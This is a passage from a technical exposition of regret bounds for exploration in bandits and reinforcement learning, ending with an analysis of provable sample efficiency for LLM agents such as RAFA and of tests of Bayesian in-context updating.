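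A different kind of bound covers the worst case. For any agent making T pulls, there is a bandit with A arms on which its expected regret is at least √(AT)/20. (Many texts write K for the number of arms and give the rate as √(KT).) At least one arm gets no more than T/A pulls, which is too few for the agent to detect an advantage of about √(A/T). If that arm is the best one, the agent can lose √(A/T) on most of its T pulls, or about √(AT) in total. A gap of this size is the hardest because the agent would notice a larger one more easily and lose less per pull to a smaller one. With five arms and 100 pulls, the hardest gap is about 0.22, so the example's gap of 0.2 is close to the worst case for a run of that length.

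But the proven minimum is small. The formula gives 1.1 for 100 pulls. A lemma in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's proof covers exactly the five-armed example and gives a slightly higher minimum. Every agent loses at least 1.87 in its first 35 pulls, averaged over which arm is the good one. The explore-then-commit agent in the previous section lost 12.2 over 100 pulls, and these bounds don't show how much of that loss was avoidable.

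### Optimism

The *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm comes close to both limits. It rests on a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty: the agent acts as if each arm were as good as the evidence plausibly allows. It pulls every arm once, and from then on pulls the arm with the highest index:

index of arm a = average reward so far + √(α ln t / (2Nₐ))

Here t is the number of the current pull, Nₐ is the number of times the agent has pulled arm a, and α sets the amount of optimism. Suppose that after 60 pulls of the five arms, one arm has paid out on 24 of 40 pulls and another on 2 of 5. With α = 2, the first has an index of 0.60 + 0.32 = 0.92 and the second 0.40 + 0.91 = 1.31. If no other arm has a higher index, the agent pulls the second, although its record is worse. If that arm keeps paying out 40% of the time, its index will fall below the first arm's after about 11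 more pulls.

If an arm chosen this way is good, the agent loses nothing. If it is poor, the pull adds evidence and reduces the bonus that made the arm attractive. The agent stops choosing a poor arm once the bonus is less than half the gap, which takes about 2α ln T / Δₐ² pulls. In the five-armed example with T = 10,000 and α close to 2, that is about 920 pulls of each poor arm, eight times the Lai–Robbins figure. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a variant, KL-UCB, that removes this excess by using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to calculate the bonus. Another variant, MOSS, achieves the worst-case rate of √(AT) up to a constant, while plain UCB has an extra logarithmic factor inside the root.

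A simpler method, epsilon-greedy, can also achieve logarithmic regret in bandits if its exploration rate falls in proportion to 1/t. However, the designer has to set the rate using a number below the smallest gap between arms, and performance drops quickly if this number isn't close to that gap.

### Why random exploration can take exponentially long

In an MDP, an agent may need a long series of correct actions before it sees any reward. For example, a corridor might have 20 doors in a row, with two buttons at each. One button opens the door and the other ends the episode, and the only reward is behind the last door. An agent that presses buttons at random reaches the reward with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs about a million episodes on average, and each extra door doubles that number.

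An agent that remembers which buttons it has tried needs at most 21 episodes. It walks through the doors it can already open and presses an untried button at the next one. A wrong press ends the episode but also reveals the right button, so the agent fails at most 20 times. This limit holds only if the agent can see which press ended the episode. If it learned only at the end whether it had succeeded, it would again have to search all 2²⁰ sequences.

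Epsilon-greedy exploration fails here for the same reason. Gheshlaghi Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such methods can take exponentially long because their random actions are undirected. An agent needs to track what it is uncertain about and plan several steps ahead to reach it.

RiverSwim, a standard test, adds a small reward that can distract the agent from a larger one. The agent starts at the downstream end of a six-state river. Swimming downstream from that state gives a reward of 0.005, while reaching the upstream end gives a reward of 1. Each attempt to swim upstream succeeds 35% of the time and moves the agent back 5% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats whatever has been rewarded so far will keep collecting 0.005, and its occasional random attempts to swim upstream will rarely take it far.

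### Optimism in environments with states

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, apply optimism to whole environments. Their algorithm, UCRL2, counts what has happened after each action in each state and forms the set of all MDPs that fit these counts. It then follows a nearly optimal policy for the MDP in this set with the highest average reward. It recalculates once the agent has taken some action in some state as many times under the current policy as it had in total before that policy began. In the corridor, an optimistic agent would assume that every untried button leads to a reward and press it to check.

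UCRL2 works without restarts. Its regret is T times the best achievable long-run average reward, minus the reward collected in T steps. The bound depends on the environment's *diameter* D: for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most D steps on average. The diameter matters because a bad experiment can put the agent somewhere that takes D steps to leave. If an action is irreversible, D is infinite and the guarantee disappears. For S states, A actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, Jaksch and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

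regret after T steps ≤ 34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ))

They also show that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which its expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), if S, A, D and T are large enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds differ by a factor of √(DS).

For a small world with ten states, ten actions and a diameter of 20, the upper bound guarantees an average loss of at most 0.1 per step, with 95% confidence, only after about three trillion steps. The lower bound shows only that in some world with these same properties, the average loss is at least 0.015 per step over the first 2,000 steps. Formulas like these show how the difficulty grows with the size of the environment, but they are a poor guide to how many steps a given task will take.

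Tighter results exist for tasks that restart. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues analyse K episodes of H steps each, for a total of T = KH interactions. Their algorithm, UCBVI, estimates the transition probabilities from counts and then works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it adds the immediate reward, the estimated value of the next state and a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries that pair more often. Untried pairs get the maximum possible value, H. The agent then takes the action with the highest total in each state.

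UCBVI has a better regret bound than UCRL2 because it measures uncertainty about a single number, the value of the next state, rather than about the probabilities of all S possible next states. This reduces the factor S in the bound to √S. UCBVI also bases its exploration bonus on how much the next state's value varies, which saves a factor of √H.

| Setting | Guaranteed regret | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
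| Bandit with A arms, T pulls | √(AT) | √(AT) |
| No restarts, diameter D, T steps (Jaksch and colleagues) | DS√(AT) | √(DSAT) |
| Episodes of H steps, T steps in all (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues) | √(HSAT), for large T | √(HSAT) |
| The same, but transition probabilities can differ at each step of an episode (*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*) | H√(SAT) or T, whichever is smaller | the same |

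The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. "For large T" in the third row means at least H³S³A interactions, with SA at least H. With ten states, ten actions and 20 steps per episode, that is 80 million interactions. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* removes this requirement by proving a bound that matches the lower bound for any number of episodes. Its result applies to the setting in the last row, where the agent in effect has to learn a separate environment for each step.

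For up to about SAH episodes, that lower bound is proportional to T, the loss of an agent that collects nothing when every step could have given a reward of 1. In the same small world, an agent may therefore still be losing a constant share of the available reward after 2,000 episodes, or 40,000 interactions. This is the worst case for a learner that treats every state as unrelated to the others. If the environment is nearly deterministic, as many puzzles are, the same algorithm's regret levels off at around SAH², apart from logarithmic factors, however many episodes follow.

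### Posterior sampling

Optimism requires the agent to find the best environment that is consistent with its data. Posterior sampling simply draws one at random. The agent starts with a prior over possible environments, and in each episode it takes four steps:

1. It draws one environment from its current beliefs.
2. It calculates the best policy for that environment.
3. It follows this policy for the whole episode.
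4. It updates its beliefs with everything it observed.

This is posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, or PSRL. In a bandit, where an episode is a single pull, it is the same as Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between medical treatments. If the agent initially considers every payout probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, its random draw for the arm with 2 payouts in 5 pulls exceeds its draw for the arm with 24 in 40 about 20% of the time. If these were the only two arms, the agent would pull the first of them that often, and less often as evidence against it accumulated.

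Keeping the same sampled environment for a whole episode is important. In the corridor, each sample specifies a right button for every door, so the agent presses the buttons it has already learned and keeps to one guess for each remaining door. If the agent drew a new sample at every step, it could keep changing direction in an environment where it had to travel a long way to learn anything.

Proofs for Thompson sampling came long after the method itself. According to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, researchers first proved logarithmic regret for it in 2012, and later work showed that its regret roughly matches UCB's guarantee on any fixed bandit. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that the PSRL guarantees available to them covered only Bayesian regret.

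### Paying for information

Optimism and posterior sampling both choose only actions that could turn out to be the best, which can waste many interactions. If the earlier lock without feedback also had a button that displayed the code but didn't open the lock, an agent could press it and open the lock on its next attempt. But posterior sampling always acts as if one particular code were correct, which would make pressing the button pointless. So it never presses the button, and tries an average of 360.5 codes. An optimistic agent doesn't press it either, because the button gives no reward even in the most favourable environment.

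A less artificial version of this problem occurs with the original lock. Suppose the agent first tries 1-2-0 and learns that 1 and 2 are correct and 0 is absent. Seven codes remain, from 1-2-3 to 1-2-9. Posterior sampling tries them one at a time, which takes four more attempts on average and up to seven. The agent would do better to enter 3-4-5, which can't open the lock but tests three digits at once. If one of them is in the code, the next attempt opens the lock. If all three are absent, entering 6-7-8 identifies the last digit, and the attempt after that opens the lock. This strategy takes 2.6 more attempts on average and at most three.

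In principle, an agent can calculate exactly how much such a test is worth by treating its own beliefs as part of the state and planning over everything it might learn. Arumugam and Griffiths calculated this ideal policy for the lock, but doing so is generally infeasible because the number of possible belief states grows exponentially with the horizon, even in a simple MDP.

*Information-directed sampling*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, is a cheaper approximation. At each step the agent chooses the action, or random mixture of actions, that minimizes

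(expected regret of this step)² / (expected information gained about the best action)

The information gained is the expected fall in *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the agent is sure which action is best and ln n when n actions are equally likely to be best. Seven codes remain, and a successful attempt counts as 1 and a failed one as 0. An attempt such as 1-2-3 has an expected regret of 6/7 and gains 0.41 units of information, so the ratio is 1.79. The attempt 3-4-5 is certain to fail, so its regret is 1, but it gains 1.15 units. Information-directed sampling chooses it because its ratio is lower, at 0.87. When all three digits are absent, the same calculation favours 6-7-8.

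The method evaluates actions only one step ahead, so it can undervalue an action whose only benefit is to make a later test possible. It also requires an estimate of how much each action would reveal, which is much harder to compute than a single sample from the agent's beliefs.

### How much prior knowledge is worth

The same ratio shows how prior knowledge saves interactions. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2016), Russo and Van Roy prove that if the ratio never exceeds some number Γ, then

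Bayesian regret after T steps ≤ √(Γ · Ent(a*) · T)

where Ent(a*) is the entropy of the best action a* under the prior. The proof is short. If the ratio is at most Γ, then the regret of each step is at most the square root of Γ times the information gained on that step. The agent can't gain more information in total than the uncertainty it started with, Ent(a*). For a fixed total, the sum of these square roots is largest when the agent gains the same amount on every step, and this gives the bound.

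For Thompson sampling in a bandit with A arms and rewards between 0 and 1, Γ is at most A/2. In the five-armed example, if every arm is equally likely to be the best, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, and the bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 per pull after about 400 pulls. If the prior gives one arm a 90% chance of being the best and each of the others 2.5%, the entropy is 0.46 and about 116 pulls are enough. If the agent already knows the best arm, the entropy is zero and there is no regret.

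The bound depends on uncertainty about the best action, which can be much smaller than uncertainty about the environment. A traveller who knows that the train is always the fastest way to work doesn't need to learn how bad the traffic is on each road. Prior knowledge is therefore most valuable when it helps the agent decide what to do, even if many other facts remain unknown.

Like other bounds on Bayesian regret, this one assumes that the prior is correct. An agent that is 90% sure of the wrong arm has the same low entropy as one that is 90% sure of the right one.

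### Measuring difficulty in large environments

Bounds that grow with the number of states are of little use for websites or text games, which can have more states than an agent could ever visit. Agents can still learn in such environments if experience in one state is informative about others. Chen and colleagues caution that, even in 2026, complete and sharp results exist only for relatively basic settings. Researchers have, however, found ways to measure difficulty by a problem's structure instead of its number of states or actions.

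*Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* introduced the *eluder dimension*, which is defined for a set of hypotheses about how much reward each action gives. An action is predictable from earlier ones if any two hypotheses that nearly agree on all the earlier actions also nearly agree on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action is predictable from those before it. Roughly, it is the largest number of times that an agent can try an action whose reward it couldn't have predicted from its earlier actions.

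Suppose a dish has eight attributes, each present or absent, and the king's enjoyment is the sum of a fixed amount for each attribute present. There are 256 possible dishes, but the agent can work out all eight amounts by trying eight well-chosen dishes. Without noise, the eluder dimension is 8. For the lock without feedback it is 719, because a failed code doesn't help the agent predict whether any other code will work until only one remains. With noisy rewards, regret bounds for optimism and posterior sampling grow roughly with the square root of the eluder dimension times T, multiplied by a term for the number of hypotheses.

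The eluder dimension can greatly overstate the difficulty of a problem, because it is based on the least helpful sequence of actions. For example, adding a button that displays the code makes a lock easy to open, but adding an action can never lower the eluder dimension.

The *decision-estimation coefficient* instead considers the agent's best choice of actions. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) define it in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* as the value of a game. The agent has a current estimate M̂ of the environment and chooses a probability distribution p over policies. An opponent then picks the true environment M from a known class to make the following quantity as large as possible:

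expected regret of p in M − γ × expected squared distance between the observations that M and M̂ predict under p

The coefficient, dec(γ), is the lowest value that the agent can hold the opponent to, for the least favourable estimate M̂. The number γ sets how much regret the agent accepts in exchange for information. If dec(γ) is small, the agent can always find a policy that either performs well or produces observations that reveal the error in its estimate. Occasionally pressing the display button is such a policy, so the coefficient is small however many codes there are. Without the button, the coefficient stays large until γ is in the hundreds.

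For a class of N possible environments, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is at most around

T · dec(γ) + γ · ln N

for the best choice of γ. In a bandit with A arms, dec(γ) is about A/γ, and balancing the two terms gives a regret of around √(AT ln N), close to the known worst-case rate. They also prove a lower bound based on a local version of the coefficient, which considers only environments close to the estimate. A large coefficient of this kind therefore means that the problem is hard for every algorithm.

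Using the coefficient requires a list of the environments the agent might face and a way to solve the game at every step. For large classes of environments, the calculation may be infeasible, even when it would save many interactions.

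## Can an LLM agent be proved to need few interactions?

The proofs for the algorithms in the previous section depend on their explicit counts or beliefs. An LLM agent has only a prompt and fixed weights, so any bound on its regret needs an assumption about how the model's predictions change as the prompt fills with experience. In *Reason for Future, Act for Now*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) assume that the model predicts exactly as an ideal Bayesian learner would. From this and a few other assumptions, they prove that an LLM agent's Bayesian regret over T interactions grows in proportion to √T. They originally posted the work in 2023 and present it as the first framework of its kind with a provable regret guarantee.

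An LLM agent can be proved to need few interactions if certain demanding conditions hold, but language models have failed tests of the main one. The bound is also almost uninformative for tasks of a few hundred steps or fewer.

### How RAFA works

Liu and colleagues call their method RAFA, after the paper's title. The agent keeps a memory of every state, action, reward and next state. At each step it does the following:

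1. It estimates from memory how the environment behaves.
2. It plans several actions ahead from the current state.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan and discards the rest.
4. It stores the result in memory, then plans again from the new state.

In the version with tree search, one LLM does all the reasoning under three prompts. The "Elite" prompt is for proposing a few candidate actions, the "Model" prompt is for predicting the state each would lead to, and the "Critic" prompt is for estimating the total future reward. With two candidates per state, a search three actions deep compares eight plans. This search takes many model calls but no interactions with the environment.

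Discarding most of the plan is sensible because its later actions depend on guesses about states the agent hasn't seen. Control engineers have long used the same idea, called model predictive control.

The agent stores new results in memory immediately but keeps planning from the older record until a *switching condition* holds. Liu and colleagues want the policy to change only when the new results are significantly informative, such as a first loss after a run of wins. In the theoretical version, the condition is that the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the environment has fallen by more than ln 2, or one bit, since the last switch, as happens when an agent rules out more than half of a set of equally likely possibilities.

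### The regret theorem

The theorem covers a single run of T steps without restarts, and defines regret as

Regret(T) = E[Σ (V*(sₜ) − V^πₜ(sₜ))], summed over t = 0, …, T − 1

Here sₜ is the state the agent has reached, and V* and V^πₜ are the discounted values of the best policy and the agent's current one. This is a Bayesian regret. Liu and colleagues prove that

Regret(T) = O( (κ + 1) · L · √(E[H₀ − H_T]) · √T / (1 − γ) + ε · T / (1 − γ) + L · E[H₀ − H_T] / (1 − γ) )

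The symbols have these meanings:

- γ is the discount factor, so 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon.
- L is an upper limit on the size of an immediate reward plus the value of a state.
- H₀ is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about the environment at the start and H_T is the entropy after T steps. The difference is how much the agent has learned.
- ε is the planner's error, the most by which its value for any action can differ from the reward and next-state value that its own model predicts.
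- κ, the *concentrability coefficient*, measures how badly the agent may predict in places where the best policy would go, relative to the places where it actually goes.

If the planner's error shrinks like 1/√T, the whole bound grows like √T. Knowledge from pretraining enters the bound through H₀, because a model that starts with less uncertainty has less to learn.

Russo and Van Roy's bound for Thompson sampling has a similar form, but RAFA's depends on everything the agent learns about the environment, not just on uncertainty about the best action. Learning useless facts therefore increases H₀ − H_T and weakens the guarantee.

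Regret here compares the agent with the best policy *from the state the agent is in*, which matters when actions are irreversible. Suppose a wrong button locks the agent in an empty room forever. The mistake adds at most about L to the regret for each step on which the agent's policy was heading for that button. Once the agent is in the room, no policy could earn anything, so the regret stops growing. This is why the theorem, unlike the bound for UCRL2, needs no limit on the environment's diameter. But it also means that an agent can have low regret without finishing its task. Liu and colleagues state their goal as completing a task in a minimum number of interactions, but the theorem doesn't bound the number of steps to completion.

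### Where the terms come from

The proof uses the plan's estimated value, Vₜ, to split the regret at each step into two parts. The first is how much the plan overestimates what the agent's policy will earn, Vₜ − V^πₜ, and the second is how much it underestimates the best policy's value, V* − Vₜ.

The overestimate comes mainly from wrong predictions. If the environments that the agent still considers plausible disagree about the value of an action, they must also disagree about what the agent will observe after taking it. The observation will therefore help to tell them apart. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates two measures of distance between probability distributions, makes this exact:

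variance of the action's predicted value ≤ 2L² × expected information gained by taking the action

The agent can gain at most H₀ − H_T of information over all T steps. This limit has to be corrected because the agent's working memory may be out of date, but an assumption described below keeps the correction to a factor of at most 4η, where η is a property of the environment. The squared prediction errors then add up to at most 8ηL² · E[H₀ − H_T], however long the run.

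√T appears here, as in Russo and Van Roy's proof, because the errors add up to at most √(T × the sum of their squares). If the squared errors over 100 steps add up to 8, the errors add up to at most √800, or about 28. If the squared errors still add up to only 8 after 10,000 steps, the limit is about 283, ten times as much for a hundred times as many steps. The total is divided by 1 − γ because each error can distort the value of everything that follows within the effective horizon.

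The total planning error has no such limit. The planner can be wrong by ε at every step, so this part of the bound grows in proportion to T. Liu and colleagues show that a planner can achieve a given ε by looking far enough ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9 and L = 1, the planner must look 45 steps ahead to achieve an error of 0.01.

Each change of policy can also add up to 4L/(1 − γ) to the regret, but changes are rare because each one requires a full bit of new information. An agent that starts with 720 equally likely environments can change its policy at most nine times, because each bit halves the number of possibilities and nine halvings leave fewer than two.

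The underestimate of the best policy is harder to control because it depends on predictions about states that the best policy would visit but the agent may never have visited. The factor κ accounts for this missing experience.

### What the theorem assumes

The main assumption, *posterior alignment*, is that for every possible memory, state and action, the LLM gives each next state and reward the same probability as an exact Bayesian learner with the correct prior would. Suppose every payout probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, and an arm has paid out on 2 of 5 pulls. The model must then give a payout on the next pull a probability of exactly 3/7. If it predicts 2/5, or if its prediction depends on the arm's name, the assumption fails.

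Liu and colleagues point out that an aligned model wouldn't automatically act well. It would still have to plan for the long term and use interactions to narrow down its beliefs.

The *regularity* assumption limits how much the agent's out-of-date memory can overstate the information an action offers. If the agent has learned at most one bit since the last switch, the information the action offered according to the old memory must be at most 4η times what it offers now. Liu and colleagues verify this for a linear model with Gaussian noise and d unknown parameters, where η = d/ln(1 + d). For ten parameters, η is about 4.2. The theorem as stated treats η as a constant and omits it.

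Many simple puzzles violate this assumption. In the combination lock without feedback on each digit, trying a code for the first time is informative, but trying it again is not, so no finite η is large enough. One failed attempt rules out 1 of 720 codes and lowers the entropy by about 0.0014, far below the 0.69 required for a switch. The theoretical agent would therefore keep its old memory and policy and enter the same wrong code forever.

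*Concentrability* means that κ is finite. Roughly, an agent that predicts well along the path it takes must also predict well along the best path. Plain RAFA does not deliberately explore, so it needs this assumption to rule out problems where it would fail without exploring. For example, suppose one arm is known to pay out half the time. The second arm's payout probability could be 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9, all equally likely. Its average is 0.45, so an agent that plans with average predictions always picks the first arm and never learns how often the second pays out. The second arm is better in four of the ten cases, and averaged over all ten, the agent loses 0.1 per pull.

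Two variants of RAFA do without concentrability by exploring deliberately. The optimistic variant adds a bonus to the predicted reward:

bonus for an action = √2 · L · √(expected information gained by taking it)

With L = 1, the unfamiliar arm starts with a bonus of 0.63, for a total of 1.08. Pulling the known arm gives no new information, so it gets no bonus and its total is 0.5. The agent therefore tries the unfamiliar arm. This method is hard to apply because someone has to calculate the expected information, which an LLM does not normally report.

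The other variant replaces average predictions with posterior sampling, so the agent plans as if one randomly drawn environment were real. To produce such draws with an LLM, Liu and colleagues suggest the *bootstrap*, which picks records from the memory at random, allowing repeats, and prompts the model with this altered history. The bootstrap matches the posterior when there is a lot of data, but it can fail badly when there is little. Early in a task most actions are untried, and resampling the memory can't produce different predictions about an action the agent has never tried.

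Both variants have the same bound as before, but without κ and with a larger constant. They still need the regularity assumption.

### What the bound means for short tasks

Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can't lose more than 1 per step, so its regret over T steps is at most T even if it learns nothing. A theorem's regret bound is informative only if it is less than T.

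Now suppose there are 720 equally likely environments, as many as the lock has codes, but with enough noise that the regularity assumption holds. The initial entropy is ln 720, or 6.58. With perfect planning, κ = 0 and a hidden constant of 1, the leading term is

10 · √(6.58 · T)

This falls below T only after about 658 steps. To guarantee an average loss of 0.1 per step, the agent would need 65,800.

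A hidden constant of 1 is generous, because with η = 1 the constant in the proof is 2√2 for plain RAFA and 4√2 for the variants. The table shows how many steps the leading term takes to fall below T.

| Equally likely environments | Constant of 1 | Plain RAFA, with κ = 0 | Optimistic or posterior-sampling variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 1,840 | 7,370 |
| 720 | 658 | 5,260 | 21,050 |
| 151,200 | 1,190 | 9,540 | 38,160 |

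With 720 environments, policy switches add at most 420 to the regret, which raises the plain figure from 5,260 to about 6,070.

Prior knowledge has a limited effect. A model that has narrowed 720 possibilities down to 10 still gets no useful guarantee for the first 230 steps, even with the most favourable constant. The effective horizon has a larger effect, because the number of steps before the guarantee becomes useful grows with its square.

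None of this shows that an LLM agent needs hundreds of steps. A good strategy opens the original lock, which gives feedback on each digit, in a few attempts. Most tasks given to LLM agents end before the theorem's guarantee starts to apply.

### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues also ran RAFA on four text-based tasks, with models that are now several generations old. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They used 100 of the harder puzzles and allowed up to 20 steps for each. For ALFWorld, a set of 134 simulated household tasks such as finding a tomato and cooling it, they used OpenAI's text-davinci-003.

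| Method | Game of 24, GPT-4 | Game of 24, GPT-3.5 | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFA, one candidate per step | 89% | 29% | – |
| RAFA, two candidates per step | 93% | 46% | 99.25% |
| Tree of thoughts, one candidate | 73% | 10% | – |
| Tree of thoughts, two candidates | 81% | 17% | – |
| Reflexion | 21% | 16% | 92.54% |
| AdaPlanner | – | – | 91.79% |
| ReAct | – | – | 61.94% |

Tree of thoughts searches through partial solutions without any feedback from the environment. It had 20 tries at each puzzle and got credit if any of them was right, while RAFA had to return a single correct formula, so RAFA's lead over it is solid. The gap to Reflexion is harder to interpret, because the Reflexion agent had to answer immediately without elaborate planning. In ALFWorld, RAFA solved 133 of the 134 tasks and Reflexion 124, a difference of nine tasks. AdaPlanner, which replans the whole task at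 each step, did better than RAFA in the first episode with the help of handwritten programs that reject bad plans. (The GPT-3.5 column uses a looser definition of success.)

Game of 24 is also an odd test of learning in an unknown environment, since the rules of arithmetic are already known. The feedback mostly caught slips, such as using the same number twice. Tic-tac-toe was closer to the theory, because RAFA treated its opponent, GPT-4, as part of the environment and had to learn how it played. Playing second, RAFA won 10% of games at first, then 50%, and finally all of them. The game is a draw when both sides play perfectly, so RAFA must have been exploiting GPT-4's mistakes. In the remaining task, rearranging blocks, RAFA used the open model Vicuna-33B and solved over 80% of the four-step problems within eight learning steps.

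The √T bound can't directly explain these results, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it does. The agents followed switching rules that the researchers set by hand, rather than calculating the entropy of their beliefs. They replanned after a rejected formula in Game of 24, after 20 failed steps in ALFWorld, and after a wrong prediction in tic-tac-toe. In ALFWorld the full history didn't fit in the prompt, so the part of the agent that predicted states received only the current episode. The planner looked two steps ahead, far short of 45, although the Critic's estimates may have made up for some of the difference. The experiments measured success rates, not regret, on tasks far shorter than any threshold in the table above. They show that planning combined with feedback worked well for these models, but that finding doesn't depend on the theorem.

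### Do language models update their beliefs like Bayesians?

Posterior alignment is partly testable. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have if the order of its data doesn't matter. This *martingale property* is

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) for every k ≥ 1

After n observations, the prediction for the next one must be the same as the prediction for any later one. For the arm with 2 payouts in 5 pulls, the next pull has a 3/7 probability of a payout. If the learner simulates that pull, with probability 3/7 it gets a payout and raises its estimate to 4/8, and with probability 4/7 it gets none and lowers its estimate to 3/8. The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 3/7. A simulated pull provides no evidence, so it must not change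 the prediction on average. If a model's predictions drift on average as it adds its own simulated data, it is not a Bayesian learner.

The researchers gave several models a series of coin flips, let them continue it, and checked for drift. After 50 real flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures were more common when they generated 100 more. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 failed clearly in the main test, and GPT-3.5 deviated in other versions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients with or without a symptom and a disease.

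A second check tested whether a model's uncertainty shrinks at the known rate it should as data accumulate. For Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 it shrank too slowly, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen little data. An agent with that overconfidence would tend to stop exploring too early.

The failures on long continuations are the least surprising because, as Falck and colleagues note, even a small chance of going off track at each step adds up. A 1% chance per step becomes a 63% chance over 100 steps. The failures on short continuations are stronger evidence. Posterior alignment must hold for every possible memory, including one that contains imagined results, so it implies the martingale property. A model that fails the test on some kind of data therefore can't satisfy posterior alignment on that data. Passing would prove much less, because a perfectly consistent learner with the wrong prior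 would also pass.

RAFA's proof does have an answer for imperfect models. Instead of exact alignment, Liu and colleagues assume that the LLM is the best fit to N pretraining records, each consisting of a history, a state, an action and its result. The regret bound then gains an extra term of order

ζ · L · √(ln(|F|/δ) / N) · T

|F| is the number of different models that training could have produced, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and ζ measures how much more often the agent meets a given situation than the pretraining data do. The term vanishes as N goes to infinity. For any real model, however, it grows in proportion to T, so the regret bound is no longer sublinear.

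It is also likely to be very large, because a situation here includes the agent's entire history. If the pretraining data came from random presses of two buttons, any particular series of 20 presses would be about a million times rarer in the data than for an agent that always chooses that series, and ζ would be at least that large. Even with the smallest possible ζ, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights would need about four quadrillion records to bring the extra loss below 0.1 per step. Neural networks usually learn from far less data than such general formulas require, but the proof gives no lower figure. The records must also come from environments drawn from the same prior as the agent's task, and text from the internet does not fit that description.

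Later tests give a more favourable picture of how models update. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs broadly follow Bayesian updating when they see flips of a biased coin. The deviations came mostly from poor priors rather than faulty updates. The models often started with a bias of their own, and flips in the prompt influenced them more than an explicit statement of the coin's bias.

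This is more reassuring for a long task, where enough data will outweigh a bad prior, than for a short one. Posterior alignment requires the right prior as well as the right updates, and an agent with only a dozen interactions relies heavily on its initial beliefs.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (*From Drift to Coherence*, 2026) extended the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same commonsense question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in context, and recorded the exact probability it gave each option. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model five of its own independent answers beforehand removed most of the drift. Fine-tuning it to be consistent also helped, with no loss of accuracy.

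Falck and colleagues' models had already seen 50 real flips, while this one had seen no data, so its early instability doesn't necessarily contradict the coin-flip result, where short continuations were fine and long ones drifted. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. They also tested whether the model's predictions were consistent with each other, not whether they were correct. Instability at the start is especially bad for an agent, because that is when the agent has the least experience and every choice depends on its predictions.

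In all three studies, the models predicted coins, numbers, patients or their own answers, but never the outcomes of actions they had chosen. RAFA's assumption is about those outcomes, so it remains a conjecture for current frontier agents. Given the results of the simpler tests, the assumption is probably false in its exact form, but it may be a fair approximation in some environments.

### Asking the model what to do

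RAFA uses its model to predict what will happen and a planner to choose actions. Many other agents use the model to choose the next action directly. *From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system of this kind with three parts. An LLM, the Planner, proposes subgoals in words, such as "grasp the teapot". An Actor with fixed skills carries them out, and a Reporter describes the result in text. The environment's behaviour and the Actor's capabilities are unknown to the Planner, so the paper represents both with one hidden variable z, which can take |Z| values.

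They assume that the pretraining data contain the subgoals that experts would choose, and that each expert knows the situation, z. Under these assumptions, they prove that a perfectly pretrained Planner uses its prompt to compute the probability of each z, and imitates the corresponding experts in proportion to those probabilities.

Like posterior sampling, such a Planner would never press the button that displays a lock's code. The experts it imitates already know the code, so their demonstrations don't show how to find it.

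He and colleagues prove that following the Planner's subgoals can be costly. For any number of episodes T, there is an environment in which

regret ≥ 0.5 · T · (1 − 1/|Z|)^T

The last factor is the probability that T independent guesses among |Z| possibilities are all wrong, as if the Planner learned nothing from each failure. With 100 possibilities and 100 episodes, the regret is at least 18. If |Z| always equals T, the regret is linear, averaging at least about 0.18 per episode for large T. But the formula implies linear regret only if the number of possibilities grows along with the number of episodes, so the result is weaker than "following the model gives linear regret" suggests. With 100 possibilities and 1,000 episodes, the lower bound on regret is only 0.02.

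Their remedy is a form of epsilon-greedy exploration. In a randomly chosen fraction of episodes, the agent ignores the Planner and follows a separate exploration policy from start to finish. That policy must be able to tell any two values of z apart. More exactly, the squared *Hellinger distance*, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, must be at least η between the episodes that it produces under each. (This η is unrelated to RAFA's.) For episodes of H steps, the regret is then at most around

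H^(3/2) · √( (T/η) · ln(c · |Z| · √T) )

where c is the largest ratio between the prior probabilities of any two values of z.

This is stronger than RAFA's theorem in one respect, because it holds for every z, not just on average over the prior. A misleading prior has surprisingly little effect. In the five-armed bandit where the agent gives one arm a 90% chance of being the best and the others 2.5% each, c is 36, which adds only 3.6 to the logarithm. The effect is small because the agent keeps exploring no matter how confident the Planner is.

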